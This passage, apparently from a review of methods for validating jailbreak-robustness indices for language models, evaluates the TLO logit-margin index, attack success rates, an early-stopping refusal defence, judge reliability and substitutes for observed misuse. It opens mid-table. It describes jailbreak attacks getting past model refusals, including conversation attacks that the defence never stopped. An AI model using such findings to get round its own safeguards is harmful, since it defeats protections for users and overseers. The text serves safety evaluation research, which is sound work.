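| Gemma template, Gemma string | 5.0 | 0.51 (0.30 to 1.04) | 23 and 20 |
| Mistral string, Qwen template | 1.7 | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.89) | 34 and 35 |
| Llama conversation, Mistral conversation | 0.0 | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.85) | 3 and 3 |
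| Mistral template, Qwen string | 3.3 | 0.18 (0.03 to 1.87) | 48 and 46 |

All nine intervals exclude zero, but they would even if TLO measured only noise. A distance can't be negative, and two noisy measurements of the same point almost never coincide, so resampling almost always produces a positive distance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals don't test against a distance of zero. Such a test would require knowing how far apart two measurements of the same combination usually are.

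The third row is the most convincing, with a lower limit of 0.73 and more than 30 successes on each side. The two largest distances are based on five or fewer successes out of 60 prompts per combination. The last row is also unstable, because the two reference groups for the template attack on Mistral had nearly the same margin before the answer, so the formula divides by about 0.06. Using only failed attacks as the harmful reference changes that coordinate from −0.18 to −3.10.

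The evidence on repeatability is indirect. Park and colleagues sampled Llama's answers repeatedly and found reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.94 for two measures of timing, but they don't report reliability for the coordinates.

#### Predicting success and stopping answers early

TLO's designers haven't tested it on an outcome outside the attack results. They used the margin to predict which responses the judge, Llama Guard, labelled as successes. The best simple signal was the first step at which refusal words overtook compliance words, with an AUROC of 0.784 over all 720 responses, compared with 0.748 for a baseline based on refusal keywords. When the AUROC was calculated within each of the 12 combinations and then averaged, this signal got 0.679 and the keyword baseline 0.702, so the signal's advantage comes from differences between combinations. The average margin over the whole answer did better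 within combinations, at 0.750, but an evaluator can calculate it only after the model has finished.

To show that the signal can be used to intervene, Park and colleagues stopped an answer and replaced it with a refusal whenever refusal words had not overtaken compliance words within the first five steps. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% (285 of 720) to 13.1% (94 of 720).

That result is useful for a defence but is only weak evidence for the index. The rule comes from the same margin that TLO analyses, and Park and colleagues say it is not independent of the diagnostic. The rule also ignores the two coordinates, since it treats every combination alike. It worked best where the coordinates showed no reliable displacement, cutting the success rate from 52.0% to 11.7%. It stopped none of the successful conversation attacks on any of the four models.

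The rule had no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions. It stopped 67% of successful attacks but also 46.0% of harmless requests placed in an attack wrapper, so much of its effect may come from reacting to the wrapper. A stricter version reduced these false alarms to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 points instead of 26.5.

TLO would pass the fourth test if defences chosen from the coordinates worked better than a single rule applied to every combination. Park and colleagues leave this open. Outsiders couldn't easily run the test on commercial models, because TLO requires the logits for every phrase on its lists. A provider might reveal the 20 most likely tokens, but these include only about 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens.

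### The missing criterion

Almost every validation study described so far, including TLO's, lacks data on the outcome that matters, which is harm from people who misuse a model. Researchers rarely observe this harm, so they check an index against the attack success rate, the rate against a judge, and the judge against human labels.

The evidence that automatic judges label responses correctly is also weak. Two of TLO's designers labelled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which the automatic judges disagreed. Choosing among three labels, they agreed on 80.4% of the responses, and after settling their differences they still classified 108 as ambiguous. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 102 of the 132 clear ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares popular judges under the same conditions, notes that researchers have usually validated their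 judges on different datasets and with different definitions of success.

Kaur judges safety tests by the medical standard for surrogate endpoints, which must predict the real outcome in the relevant patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Four available substitutes for observed misuse differ in how closely they resemble it and how much data they provide.

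#### Attacks of a kind the index has never met

The easiest substitute to obtain is the success rate of attacks from families that were not used to calculate the index or the original rate. A tester could run such attacks on 30 or more models, which is enough for a useful partial correlation. The results still have to be judged, so the tester should use human judges or a different judge from the one used for the original rate, to avoid repeating the same errors.

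The held-out attacks also need to be as strong as those of a real attacker. Timm and colleagues found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when an expert guided the choice of techniques as when they combined techniques at random. The expert-guided results suggest that Grok 4.5 no longer has its predecessor's weakness in biology, but combining techniques at random produced more jailbreaks overall on the newer model than on the older one.

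#### Expert time and cost

The time experts need to break a model is closer to what a skilled attacker faces, and it doesn't depend on a fixed list of attacks. But too little data has been published to validate any index. The UK AI Security Institute compared only two systems, which a random index would rank correctly half the time. FAR.AI's prices cover four models, two of which were never broken, so a random ranking would agree with the prices one time in twelve. Expert time is a realistic criterion only if testing bodies time their experts on many more models and publish the results.

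#### What happens after release

Developers could also count the jailbreaks that people report after a model's release, but that count depends heavily on how many people attack the model. Ten reports from 500 attackers are a worse result than 30 from 4,000, and nobody knows the number of attackers after a release. Public contests avoid this problem because the organiser records every attempt.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closest to using an outcome of this sort. The researchers generate a candidate model's responses in conditions as close as possible to real use and estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. After release, they measure real traffic the same way and compare the results with their estimates. The simulation generally predicted the observed rates better than traditional evaluations did.

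This is a real held-out outcome, so a developer could use it to test whether an index improves on a success rate. It has two limits as a criterion for jailbreak indices. The same measurement procedure produces the prediction and the outcome, so the judge's consistent errors would cancel out and go unnoticed. Real traffic also probably contains few determined attackers, so a model that rarely misbehaves in use could still be easy for one of them to break.

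#### Measured help to attackers

The criterion closest to actual harm is how much a successful attack helps the person who carries it out. This is difficult to test with dangerous requests, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon and following them would be unsafe. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then attacking the models and grading their answers.

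All eight attacks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92% from the model's usual level. An attack success rate would count an attack that returns wrong answers the same as one that returns right answers, so accuracy under attack adds information in this case.

An index may add less information for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and found that the models kept their capabilities. If every successful attack leaves a model's abilities intact, the accuracy measure is almost constant and adds little to the success rate.

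Some developers estimate the help by calculation instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests a defence that screens a model's inputs and outputs, treats a dangerous project as a chain of steps and assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project would then be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. If the model answers related questions alike, or if the attacker can look up the missing steps elsewhere, the true figure could be far higher. Checking an index against such a calculation would rely on the same assumptions.

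#### Deliberate contrasts

An evaluator without outcome data can still test whether an index responds to a known difference in safety. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes comparing models that are matched on capability but differ in safety, and varying the judge and the automated auditor to see whether the scores depend on the model or on the testing setup. A model and a copy with its refusals removed would be a suitable pair.

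Kaur's analysis shows why an attack's success rate on safe models matters. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attack also succeeds 85% of the time on safe models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a tester can't use that rate alone to judge how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides.

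Telling a model apart from a copy with its refusals removed is an easy test, since removing refusals changes behaviour so much that even a crude index would detect it. In a harder test, the evaluator would weaken the safeguards of several models by different amounts until they had the same attack success rate, then check whether the index predicts which of them experts break first.
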